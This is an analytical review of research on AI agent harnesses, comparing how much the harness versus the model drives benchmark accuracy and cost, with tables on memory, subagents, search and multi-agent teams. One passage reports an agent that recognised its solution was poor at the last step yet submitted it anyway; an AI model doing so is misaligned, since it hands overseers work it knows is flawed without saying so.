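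The largest effects were on cost. In some cases, switching from the general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold reduction equals roughly two years of progress.

They also asked whether the model or the harness explains more of the variation in accuracy. If p is the share of tasks that an agent solves, their regression has the form

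log(p / (1 − p)) = b + β · log(cost) + x

where b is a separate constant for each benchmark and x is a constant for either the model or the harness. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Without x, the equation had an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that benchmark and cost accounted for about half of the variation. Adding constants for harnesses improved the fit more than adding constants for models.

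That result is about accuracy at a given cost, and I would be wrong to read it as a general ranking of the two.

Two features of the equation favour the harness over the model. First, stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost term can absorb some of the effect of model strength. Second, most specialised harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the equation can fit each of them to that benchmark, but it gives a model the same constant on every benchmark. It would therefore fit badly for a model that is excellent at coding and poor at browsing.

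The gains are also measured against HAL's general harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues note that the specialised harnesses would have shown far larger gains over a baseline without tools. They also warn that some of these harnesses may be too closely tailored to their own benchmark to work elsewhere.

On ScienceAgentBench, a harness that has the model debug its own programs made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, moving to a harness called Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others, and any two models kept the same ranking order only about 58% of the time. Most improvements in training algorithms help nearly every model. A harness change whose effect depends on the model is harder to build on, because a developer may have to find the gain again when the model changes.

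HAL has too few results over time to show whether harnesses have been improving or how much more they could improve. Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to stay important or become more so, but they offer this as a personal view.

### Popular products against simple loops

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI tune for their own models, give those models longer time horizons than generic loops do. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. Triframe is somewhat more elaborate than ReAct. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals.

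METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating both horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, about what chance would give. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Codex did worse, but the difference is not statistically significant.

One possible explanation was that Claude Code needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed.

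A better explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, checking and correcting the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code recognised that its solution was poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, then submitted it anyway. A person checking the work might have rejected it. METR's test can't measure how much a harness helps when someone supervises the agent in this way.

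The test also does not rule out moderate gains. METR's connections to both products were still rough, and a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better, though METR doubted that it would more than double the horizon.

Liu and Han got tighter bounds by using a repeated run as the control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same agent also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

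The pairing of model and harness still mattered. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not continue responses that hit the output limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found similarly mixed results when it compared vendors' harnesses with a simple one on 570 cases. DeepSeek gained 4.4 points from its vendor's harness, GLM lost 6.8, and the differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen were not distinguishable from zero.

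Models may have seen public benchmark tasks in training, so *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 tasks made up of private repository tasks and recent contest problems. The vendor's own harness scored 1.25 points lower than a neutral harness with Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5, and both intervals included zero. With Opus, the difference depended heavily on the type of task. Anthropic's harness scored 9 points lower on repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and only 19 of the 80 tasks were contest problems, so it needs a new test.

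Richer harnesses showed no clear advantage on longer work either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same repository. With four recent models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, none of the three richer harnesses completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent, and one combination of model and harness had a completion rate 29 points lower. However, each request started a new conversation, so the agents had less need for a harness that manages a very long history.

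### When the harness matters more than the model

These results seem to contradict *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its "binding constraint" thesis is that, on long tasks and among models of comparable strength, the choice of harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model. The paper argues that a model receives only the information the harness gives it, so recovering from errors and keeping track of a long task depend heavily on the harness.

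Zhang and colleagues take some of their evidence from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% in that harness to 55.4% in Claude Code. Different teams built and ran these agents, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

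Their minimal harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved version compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failures. The full version added checks on the model's work, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The scores, in percent, are averages of two runs:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
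|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. Variance is measured in squared points, so the typical spread in points was about 2.8 times as large.

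The models' scores were close together partly because Zhang and colleagues chose three models within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard. That choice fits a thesis about comparable models, but the ratio depends heavily on it. If a hypothetical fourth model had scored 30% in the minimal harness, the variance across models in that harness would have risen from 1.7 to about 102, far above the average variance across harnesses of 18.5.

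The harnesses may also have started from an unusually low level. With the full harness, GPT-5.4 solved 63.5 of the 100 tasks. Annotators had estimated that 91 of the 100 would take a person less than an hour, so GPT-5.4 solved at most 70% of those. In Liu and Han's experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved 70 to 72% of tasks in that difficulty range with mini-SWE-agent. The comparison is rough because the samples and settings differed. Zhang and colleagues limited agents to 50 steps and each response to 4,096 tokens, and some of the gain from their full harness may have come from helping agents work within those limits.

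Studies that compare a wider range of models find the reverse ordering. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) ran twelve models in one harness and varied the harness for two of them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in both a common harness and its vendor's own. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) is a smaller comparison that used two models and 50 tasks.

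| Study | Range of models | Spread across models | Spread across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three, chosen for similar scores | 2.5 to 5 points | 8.5 to 13 points |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | Two | 4 to 10 points | 2 to 8 points |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Twelve, scoring 4.3% to 21.1% | 16.8 points | 4.9 to 7.2 points |
| Shi and colleagues | Eight, from GPT-5 nano to frontier models | about 45 points | about 9 points |

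The last two rows don't refute the thesis, because it excludes models of very different strength. *MASEval* (2026) supports this narrow form of the thesis. It found that changing the harness made a difference comparable to changing the model within the same capability tier. Still, Liu and Han's results suggest that the thesis has limited practical importance. If two models are nearly equal and both harnesses are competent, switching either the model or the harness may change the results no more than repeating an identical run would, and the ratio of the two effects then means little.

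In *Harness-Bench* (2026), whether gains shrank or grew as models got stronger depended on how strictly the researchers defined success.

### Where the large gains come from

Many of the largest gains come from comparisons in which one harness leaves the model with an obvious handicap. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Sydney Lewis in which agents worked within a tight context window. Better management of that window raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The harness would have had less to fix if the window had been much larger.

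Missing abilities in the model can have a similar effect. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with two harnesses that plan before acting and found a 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. But Starace had turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable. The ReAct agent also had different web tools from the other two. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14.

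Some large differences are harder to explain. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as looking things up, comparing options and making plans. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 of them in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. All four are working products, so the results for coding may not carry over to everyday tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compared 66 combinations of model and harness, links much of the variation to how a harness reports failures, resumes interrupted work and decides that a task is finished. It ran each combination once and did not test these explanations by changing one feature at a time.

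For autonomous coding, then, the evidence suggests that a competent minimal harness brings a large gain and that anything richer adds only a little on average. This also helps reconcile METR's result with the HAL data, in which Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. The two comparisons used different baselines and tasks.

### Similar scores at very different prices

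METR compared what agents could do with generous token budgets, whereas the hundredfold differences in HAL are in the cost of reaching the same accuracy. Both results can hold because two harnesses may solve the same tasks at very different costs. In Vats and Golev's comparison, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although their pass rates differed by no more than 8 points. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that costs differed by a factor of 5 to 30 between two harnesses running the same models.

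Part of the difference comes from text the harness sends with every step. In Liu and Han's experiment, the standing instructions and tool definitions took up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 100 steps, that adds up to 1.66 million tokens versus 80,000. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task as OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks.

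But a lighter harness is not always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens because its history kept growing. In some of Liu and Han's other combinations of model and tasks, the cheapest and most expensive harnesses differed in cost by less than 10%.

Arjmandi initially misread how different harnesses reported reused input, so an earlier version of the study overstated the neutral harness's costs by roughly five to eight times. After the correction, that harness still cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own harness when both ran Opus 4.8, but usage records are missing, so it is uncertain which one actually costs less.

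A harness that needs less computation per task can accelerate research even when scores stay the same. If a company with a fixed stock of chips finds a harness that needs a quarter of the computation, it can run four times as many agents, which is a one-time multiplier on its research output.

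## Component tests: whether tools, memory, search and extra agents add up

Richer coding harnesses may add so little on average because the extra components each do almost nothing, or because each helps by itself but fixes the same failures as the others. Experimenters have to switch components on and off separately to find out which explanation is right.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an ablation as removing one component and rerunning the test with everything else fixed. The result depends on what else is in the harness. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks in a minimal harness, 60 with a test runner, 60 with a second agent that reviews the code, and 60 with both. Adding either component to the minimal harness gains 20 tasks, but removing either from the full harness loses none, because the other catches the same bugs. A developer who relied on the ablation results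 might remove both components and lose all 20 tasks.

Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores with one component, s(AB) for the score with both, and s(0) for the score with neither. The interaction between them is

I = s(AB) − s(A) − s(B) + s(0)

When two components stack fully, I is zero and the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains. In the example, I = 60 − 60 − 60 + 40 = −20. A positive I would mean that each component makes the other more useful.

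Measuring every interaction between components requires testing every combination. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) does this for an agent that translates mathematics into the proof language Lean. The agent has three tools (a specialised translation model, compiler feedback, and search for definitions), which makes 2³ = 8 configurations. Six components would need 64. Testing each component alone and then all of them together takes far fewer runs and shows whether the combined gain equals the sum of the individual gains, but it doesn't show which components overlap.

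### Six components on one benchmark

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built NanoHarness, a modular harness based on mini-SWE-agent, with six additions that can be switched on separately. They tested it on ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks. In each task, the agent must write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, which it can run to see what it does.

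The table gives the change in score, in points, relative to mini-SWE-agent. A subagent is a helper agent that works on part of the task with a fresh history and reports back to the main agent.

| Addition | What it does | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Separate commands to read, write, edit and find files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | Study the existing program, compare outputs, review the submission | +5.91 | +4.46 |
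| Context compression | Shortens the history when it grows long | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| Sum of these three | | +5.62 | +4.15 |
| Planning | Keeps a to-do list of up to ten items | small gain | small gain |
| Skills | Written procedures that the agent loads when needed | modest gain | larger gain |
| General subagents | Requirements, design, coding, testing, repair | loss | loss |
| All six together | | +7.37 | +6.21 |
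| Net gain needed from planning, skills and general subagents for exact stacking | | +1.75 | +2.06 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the combined gain is not simply the sum of the parts, though the totals are close to that sum. Planning and skills helped and general subagents hurt, so the three together could have added a net two points or so, though that may be a little high.

But the near match may be a coincidence, with two interactions offsetting each other. Used alone with Qwen, compression cut the number of steps by 41% and prompt tokens by 54%. In the full harness, which included compression, steps rose by 28% and prompt tokens by 16%. Compression therefore seems to have done much less there, perhaps because subagents did a lot of the reading in their own histories. If most of its harm also disappeared, the gains from the helpful components must have overlapped, because tools and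 task-specific subagents alone would add up to 10.48 points and the full harness gained only 7.37. Running the full harness without compression would test this, but that is not among the eight configurations Hu and colleagues ran. If compression still lowered the score by 4.86 points in the full harness, removing it would raise the score to about 55, well above the 52.3 that the same model reached in Claude Code.

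Diminishing returns are clearer in the results. With Qwen, task-specific subagents alone added 5.91 points, and the other five additions together added only 1.46 more. Claude Code, with far more engineering behind it, scored another 2.08 points higher. Results with DeepSeek were similar. Differences of one or two points may also be noise, given how much scores can vary between repeated runs of an unchanged agent on other benchmarks.

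The best component probably helped by correcting how the agent explored. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen tended either to run the existing program far too often or to start coding after only a few trials. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, it made 133 trials and passed 25% of the tests. With NanoHarness, it made 43 trials and passed 68%. On a calendar program, NanoHarness increased the number of trials from 3 to 45, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

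A component that hurts in one setting can help in another. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) added components one at a time to a GPT-6 Astra agent that controls robots. Over 42 tasks, history compression raised the average score from 22.8 to 28.0 and cut token use by two thirds. A robot's old observations may matter less than a program's detailed requirements. A feedback subagent raised the score to 30.0, while an execution subagent lowered it to 21.6. A planning subagent improved the average but cut the score on one of the five task groups from 31.7 to 19.2.

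In one case, the gains did not fade as components were added. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) tests agents that work with images, adding components in sequence to two models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Basic tools raised the average score by 3.8 and 4.3 points, respectively. A layer that describes the tools fully and tidies their output added 3.4 and 3.2. Upgrading the memory from text descriptions of images to images the agent can reuse came last and added 3.1 and 4.5. These components depend on each other, since a memory for images is useless until some tool produces them. The sequence therefore can't show how much each would have gained alone, but it shows that a later addition can help as much as the first if it supplies something that was missing.

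### Memory against plain retrieval

Memory systems turn an agent's history into summaries, extracted facts or a graph of connected notes before anyone asks about it, and later look things up in that store. Plain retrieval, which is much simpler, cuts the raw history into chunks and fetches the ones most similar to the question.

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval on three benchmarks of long conversations, using three models. It adjusted each system to retrieve a roughly comparable share of its store. The memory system scored below a baseline that retrieves twice in 90 of the 99 comparisons, and it beat a single round of retrieval in only 22.

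Much of the loss happened while the systems were building their stores. Some facts disappeared in summaries. Others survived but were split across several notes, mixed with unrelated material, or reworded, so the search no longer found them. This resembles the harm from compression on ProgramBench.

Scores rose when He and colleagues let memory systems, including SimpleMem, search the raw history as well. On the benchmark LongMemEval, Qwen3.6-27B answered 9.0% of questions correctly with no access to the history, 81.4% with plain retrieval, 73.6% with SimpleMem, and 82.8% with SimpleMem plus the raw history. Retrieval alone added about 72 points, memory alone added 65, and the two together added 74, so their gains overlap almost completely.

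The choice of baseline can also determine whether a memory system appears to help. In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) changed only the embedding model, the component that measures how similar two texts are. Mem0, a memory system, beat retrieval by 11 points when retrieval used a small embedding model, but lost by 1.2 points when retrieval used a better one from a cloud provider. Wang also found that an agent using its own notes was 42% accurate, compared with 47% for basic retrieval. Anthropic found that a folder of notes helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a search benchmark, but it compared the notes with no notes at all, so the two findings are consistent.

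Many of these benchmarks ask the agent to recall something a user once said, which favours retrieval. He et al. acknowledge this and found that matching rare keywords alone scored above 50% on some of them. *Keep It InMind* (2026) used 125 harder tasks, in which the agent must apply a stored fact that the question only hints at. The best of six memory systems succeeded on 14.4% and plain retrieval on 16.0%, a difference of two tasks. Memory systems therefore did not beat plain retrieval on the harder tasks either, although all the scores were too low to rank the methods with much confidence.

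Memory of past tasks is more important for compounding, because an agent's earlier work could make its later work easier. He et al. tested four memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, against a baseline that put the records of similar past tasks into the prompt unchanged. Condensing long records into short workflows or strategies could beat the baseline on web tasks, but several of the systems did worse than the baseline on tool-use tasks. A small model may be poor at condensing records this way, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

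### A ladder from chat to several agents

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on which components add to the gains from others. Its tasks are from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions in which people competed to train the most accurate machine-learning model. An agent's percentile is the share of human entries it beats, and the agent can also earn a medal. Brilliantov and colleagues rebuilt common types of harness in one codebase and ran them on the same hardware, mostly with the same model, GLM 5.2.

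On the lowest rung, the model works through a chat interface. It receives a description of the data and returns a complete program. The harness runs the program and, if it crashes, sends back the error. On the next rung, the model gets a coding environment where it can look at the data, edit files and run code itself. Both setups allowed up to six hours to produce one submission. Moving from chat to the coding environment brought by far the largest gain in the study, and even the much weaker Gemma 4 31B benefited.

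The next rung adds search. The harness runs a series of these coding sessions for 24 hours, and each session can start from an earlier solution and its documentation. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the starting point. "Chain" always continues from the latest solution, and "greedy" from the one with the best validation score, which is the agent's own estimate of its accuracy. "Independent attempts" start from nothing every time. The fourth rule, UCB1, continues from the solution with the highest value of

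q + 0.75 · √( ln(N + 1) / (c + 1) )

where N is the number of solutions so far and c is how many sessions have already started from this one. The term q runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the solution, or the best of its descendants, ranks among all of them. The square root is a bonus for solutions that few sessions have followed up.

The rung above search is autonomy, which uses less machinery. One session, which Brilliantov and colleagues call Malena, runs for the full 24 hours and decides what to try. It has a few extra tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background. On the top rung, either the session may delegate work to subagents, or three sessions run in parallel, with or without being able to message each other.

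The table gives average percentiles after 24 hours. The multi-agent tests used a smaller set of 14 tasks, so they have their own single-session baseline.

| Configuration | Tasks | Answer chosen | Best answer found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 29 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Chain | 29 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 29 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 29 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
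| One autonomous session | 29 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| One autonomous session | 14 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| With delegation | 14 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 |
| Three sessions | 14 | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three sessions with messages | 14 | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

No search strategy was significantly better than another. The largest difference, 2.7 percentile points between UCB1 and independent attempts, had a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. None of the multi-agent additions helped significantly, and messages between sessions clearly lowered the medal rate, from 55.7% to 33.3%. The three sessions shared one GPU, which may explain part of the drop.

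In tests by Brilliantov and colleagues, the autonomous session won medals on 59.4% of tasks, 6.6 to 11.9 points more than the four search strategies, and all four differences were significant. This is an exception to their summary that nothing beyond the coding environment brought a significant gain, although the gain came from removing the search program.

Small parts of the harness still mattered. Removing the tools for background jobs and for checking time and hardware lowered the medal rate by 8.9 points. Removing only the job tools made no significant difference, so the agent probably needed to be able to check the time. But automatic messages about elapsed time lowered the medal rate by 10.6 points. Apparently the agent benefits from being able to check the time, but not from repeated interruptions with time updates.

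The agent's records suggest that an outer search program adds so little because the search tree it imposes mostly replaces searching the agent would do anyway. On a task to identify individual whales from photographs, the agent settled on a two-stage design within the first 17 of 80 recorded checkpoints. It spent the other 63 on targeted changes, such as a different network or a higher image resolution, and kept reusing its earlier code.

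The study also includes a small stacking test like the one on ProgramBench. Brilliantov and colleagues added several aids to the six-hour session: tools for time and jobs with scheduled reminders, access to a library of trained models, encouragement to delegate, and stricter validation rules. The separate effects on the percentile sum to 3.9 points, while the full package gained 2.8. For the medal rate, the separate effects sum to 3.7 points, and the package gained 5.0. The package gained less than the sum on one measure and more on the other, so the differences are probably noise. Adding delegation, the model library and the validation rules together to a 12-hour autonomous session brought no significant gain.

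### One session against four elaborate harnesses

A rebuilt component may be worse than the original, so Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published harnesses for machine-learning engineering. MLEvolve builds a tree of candidate programs and combines ideas from different branches. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and tests each in a separate copy of the code. AiScientist delegates to subagents and records its progress in shared files. ScienceFlow runs exploratory workers under a central controller. Every harness had the same hardware and 24 hours on 30 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each won a medal.

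| Harness | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autonomous session | 60.0 | 62.5 | 44.4 |
| Arbor | 60.0 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| AiScientist | 52.2 | 47.1 | 45.6 |
| MLEvolve | 50.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| ScienceFlow | not run | 24.4 | 34.4 |

Arbor's lead with DeepSeek is not significant, and no elaborate harness significantly beat the single session on any of these three models. Only the much weaker Gemma 4 31B did better in one of the elaborate harnesses than in the single session, on percentile but not on medals. On NatureBench, where agents try to beat published scientific results, AiScientist and the single session performed about equally, and MLEvolve did much worse.

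Brilliantov and colleagues built the winning system, so they may have tuned it better than its rivals. They did put real work into the rivals too, for example by fixing a fault that made MLEvolve's calls fail with GLM 5.2 and by trying Arbor with three times as long for each experiment, which did not change its medal rate. A defender of elaborate harnesses could still reasonably ask for a comparison run by a third party.

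Elaborate harnesses may be cheaper to run. With GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 for the single session and about $2 for AiScientist, because the single session repeatedly resends its growing history. But a day on the GPU costs $24 to $85, so the saving is a modest part of the total.

With strong models, harnesses that combine search trees, shared records and teams of agents perform the same as or worse than one session with a few tools. This is fairly discouraging evidence for compounding, because the combined harnesses should be far ahead if each component added something lasting. The result covers only one kind of work and existing components, so a better component could still help. But it suggests that adding more of the same kinds of components will not produce steady gains.

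### More attempts help only if someone can recognise a good one

In the ladder experiment, independent attempts found answers about as good as the autonomous session's (71.0 compared with 71.2), but finished five points behind because they more often submitted the wrong one.

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

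1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time. An agent that can't tell which attempt worked, and picks one at random, still succeeds only 20% of the time. If it can identify a successful attempt half the time when one exists, it succeeds about 45% of the time. Requiring a majority of the attempts to be correct would work less than 1% of the time, since at least six of the ten would have to succeed. Picking the most common answer can do better when wrong answers differ from one another, but this is less useful for code because two programs are rarely identical.

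Results on MLE-bench follow this pattern. A single session reached an average percentile of 55.2. With independent attempts over 12 hours, the best answer reached 68.0 and the chosen answer 62.6. Another 12 hours raised the best answer by 3.0 points and the chosen answer by only 1.7.

Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the scores are hard to compare because each attempt sets aside different data for its own validation. One attempt may report a higher score just because its validation data were easier. When they gave all attempts a common starting point with a shared validation method, the gap between the best answer found and the one chosen shrank from 5.4 points to 2.0. But the chosen answer was no better than before, and the best answer's score fell from 68.0 to 63.3, presumably because the attempts had become less varied.

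Another problem with voting is that similar models tend to fail on the same tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured this in their repair experiment, which had 30 agents across two Claude models. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of 55 software tasks, so a vote would have got 42% of the tasks wrong. The average agent failed on 36%, although the difference could be chance. If all tasks had been equally hard and the agents had failed independently at the average rate, a majority would have failed on about 4 of the 55. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 agents failed.

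These agents were very similar, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the experiment close to the weakest possible test of diversity. Models from different companies might fail on fewer of the same tasks, whereas more samples from one model mostly repeat the same failures. A reliable checker can pick out the correct answer when only one agent in 30 solves a task, but neither a checker nor a vote can help when all of them fail.

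### When extra agents help and when they hurt

Agents working as a team can divide a task and check each other's work, as well as vote. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled study of such teams. It covers 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements: a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent works alone and the system combines their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks work, a decentralised team debates as equals, and a hybrid team mixes the two. All arrangements had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

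The table shows the percentage change in average score relative to a single agent, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as about +81%.

| Benchmark | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to split into parts. One agent can read company filings while another looks for news, and a coordinator combines the results. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third did anything necessary, and the agents' messages to each other used up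 much of the budget.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents bring negative returns once a single agent scores above about 45%. This fits the idea that components overlap more when there is less left to fix, but the evidence for the threshold looks weak. The single agent scored 35% on financial analysis and 57% on the Minecraft tasks, but financial analysis is also easier to divide among agents. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether the baseline score or the ease of dividing the task explains the results. On the office tasks, the single agent scored 63%, and a decentralised team still improved on it by 6%. The software and terminal results also come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

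The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold. This figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

The equal budget makes this a fair test of how agents are organised, but developers often add agents to spend more computation. A team that does worse than a single agent on the same total budget might do better if each member had that full budget. The three parallel sessions on MLE-bench come closer to that case, since each ran for the whole 24 hours, but the submitted answer was still not significantly better.

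The subagents in NanoHarness follow the same pattern. Helpers for studying the existing program, comparing outputs and reviewing the submission raised the score, while general helpers for design, coding and testing lowered it, although both kinds made the agent call far more tools. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement of agents for 87% of held-out configurations, which suggests that developers can often predict which arrangement will suit a task. But the model explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it predicts the size of the gain much less well.

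## Weaker and stronger models compared: whether the gain shrinks

If later models can do on their own what earlier models needed a harness to do, the same harness should add less to each stronger model. To test this, researchers can run a minimal harness and a richer one on a range of models and see whether the difference in score narrows as the models get stronger. Even if it does, a developer might still build a different harness that helps the stronger models as much as the first helped the weaker ones.

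### Other causes of a narrowing gap

Benchmark saturation can produce the same pattern without any absorption. Suppose a harness always fixes a quarter of the tasks that a model would otherwise fail. It adds 15 points to a model that scores 40%, 5 points to one that scores 80%, and 1 point to one that scores 96%. Dividing each gain by the model's original failure rate gives 25% in all three cases. This correction is rough because the tasks that a high-scoring model still fails are usually the hardest.

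Task-specific training is harder to correct for. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have had extra training on the kind of issue repair that SWE-bench tests, which would make them depend less on a harness on that benchmark. A model that has practised on thousands of bugs will probably reproduce the fault and rerun the tests without prompting. In a sense, it has absorbed part of the harness's role, but this may not extend to work it wasn't trained to do.

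Whether the gain appears to shrink also depends on which harnesses are compared. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five harnesses on 18 tasks with four small open models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lead of their own harness, Mingbird, over its best rival fell from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.07 with the largest, but the gap between the best and worst harness grew from 0.65 to 0.78. Mingbird's lead narrowed because it was close to the maximum score while a rival caught up. The gap between best and worst stayed wide because mini-SWE-agent did badly with every model, mostly because the models could not keep to its reply format. Wang and Huang conclude that their data are not enough to determine whether harnesses matter more or less as models grow. Results from models this small are weak evidence about frontier models,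 but the same problem can affect comparisons of larger ones.

### Coding benchmarks on which the gain fell

Hu and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scores for mini-SWE-agent and several other harnesses running the same Claude models. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, led mini-SWE-agent by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.47 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus-2, a minimal harness that offers only a command line.

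The table combines the two sets of results. "Tools" is the name of a leaderboard entry. The last column is the gain divided by the failure rate in the minimal harness.

| Richer harness | Model | Score in minimal harness (%) | Gain (points) | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9 | 5.5 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 9.6 | 20% |
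| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 10.4 | 22% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9 | 7.5 | 21% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6 | 5.6 | 17% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 14.7 | 23% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 12.4 | 20% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 4.2 | 8% |

The effect of OpenHands and SWE-agent fell by almost half between the two Sonnets, even after correcting for saturation. With the same correction, the drop for Tools almost disappears. The exact shares are not very reliable, because leaderboard entries can differ in more than the harness and repeated runs of one agent can differ by several points.

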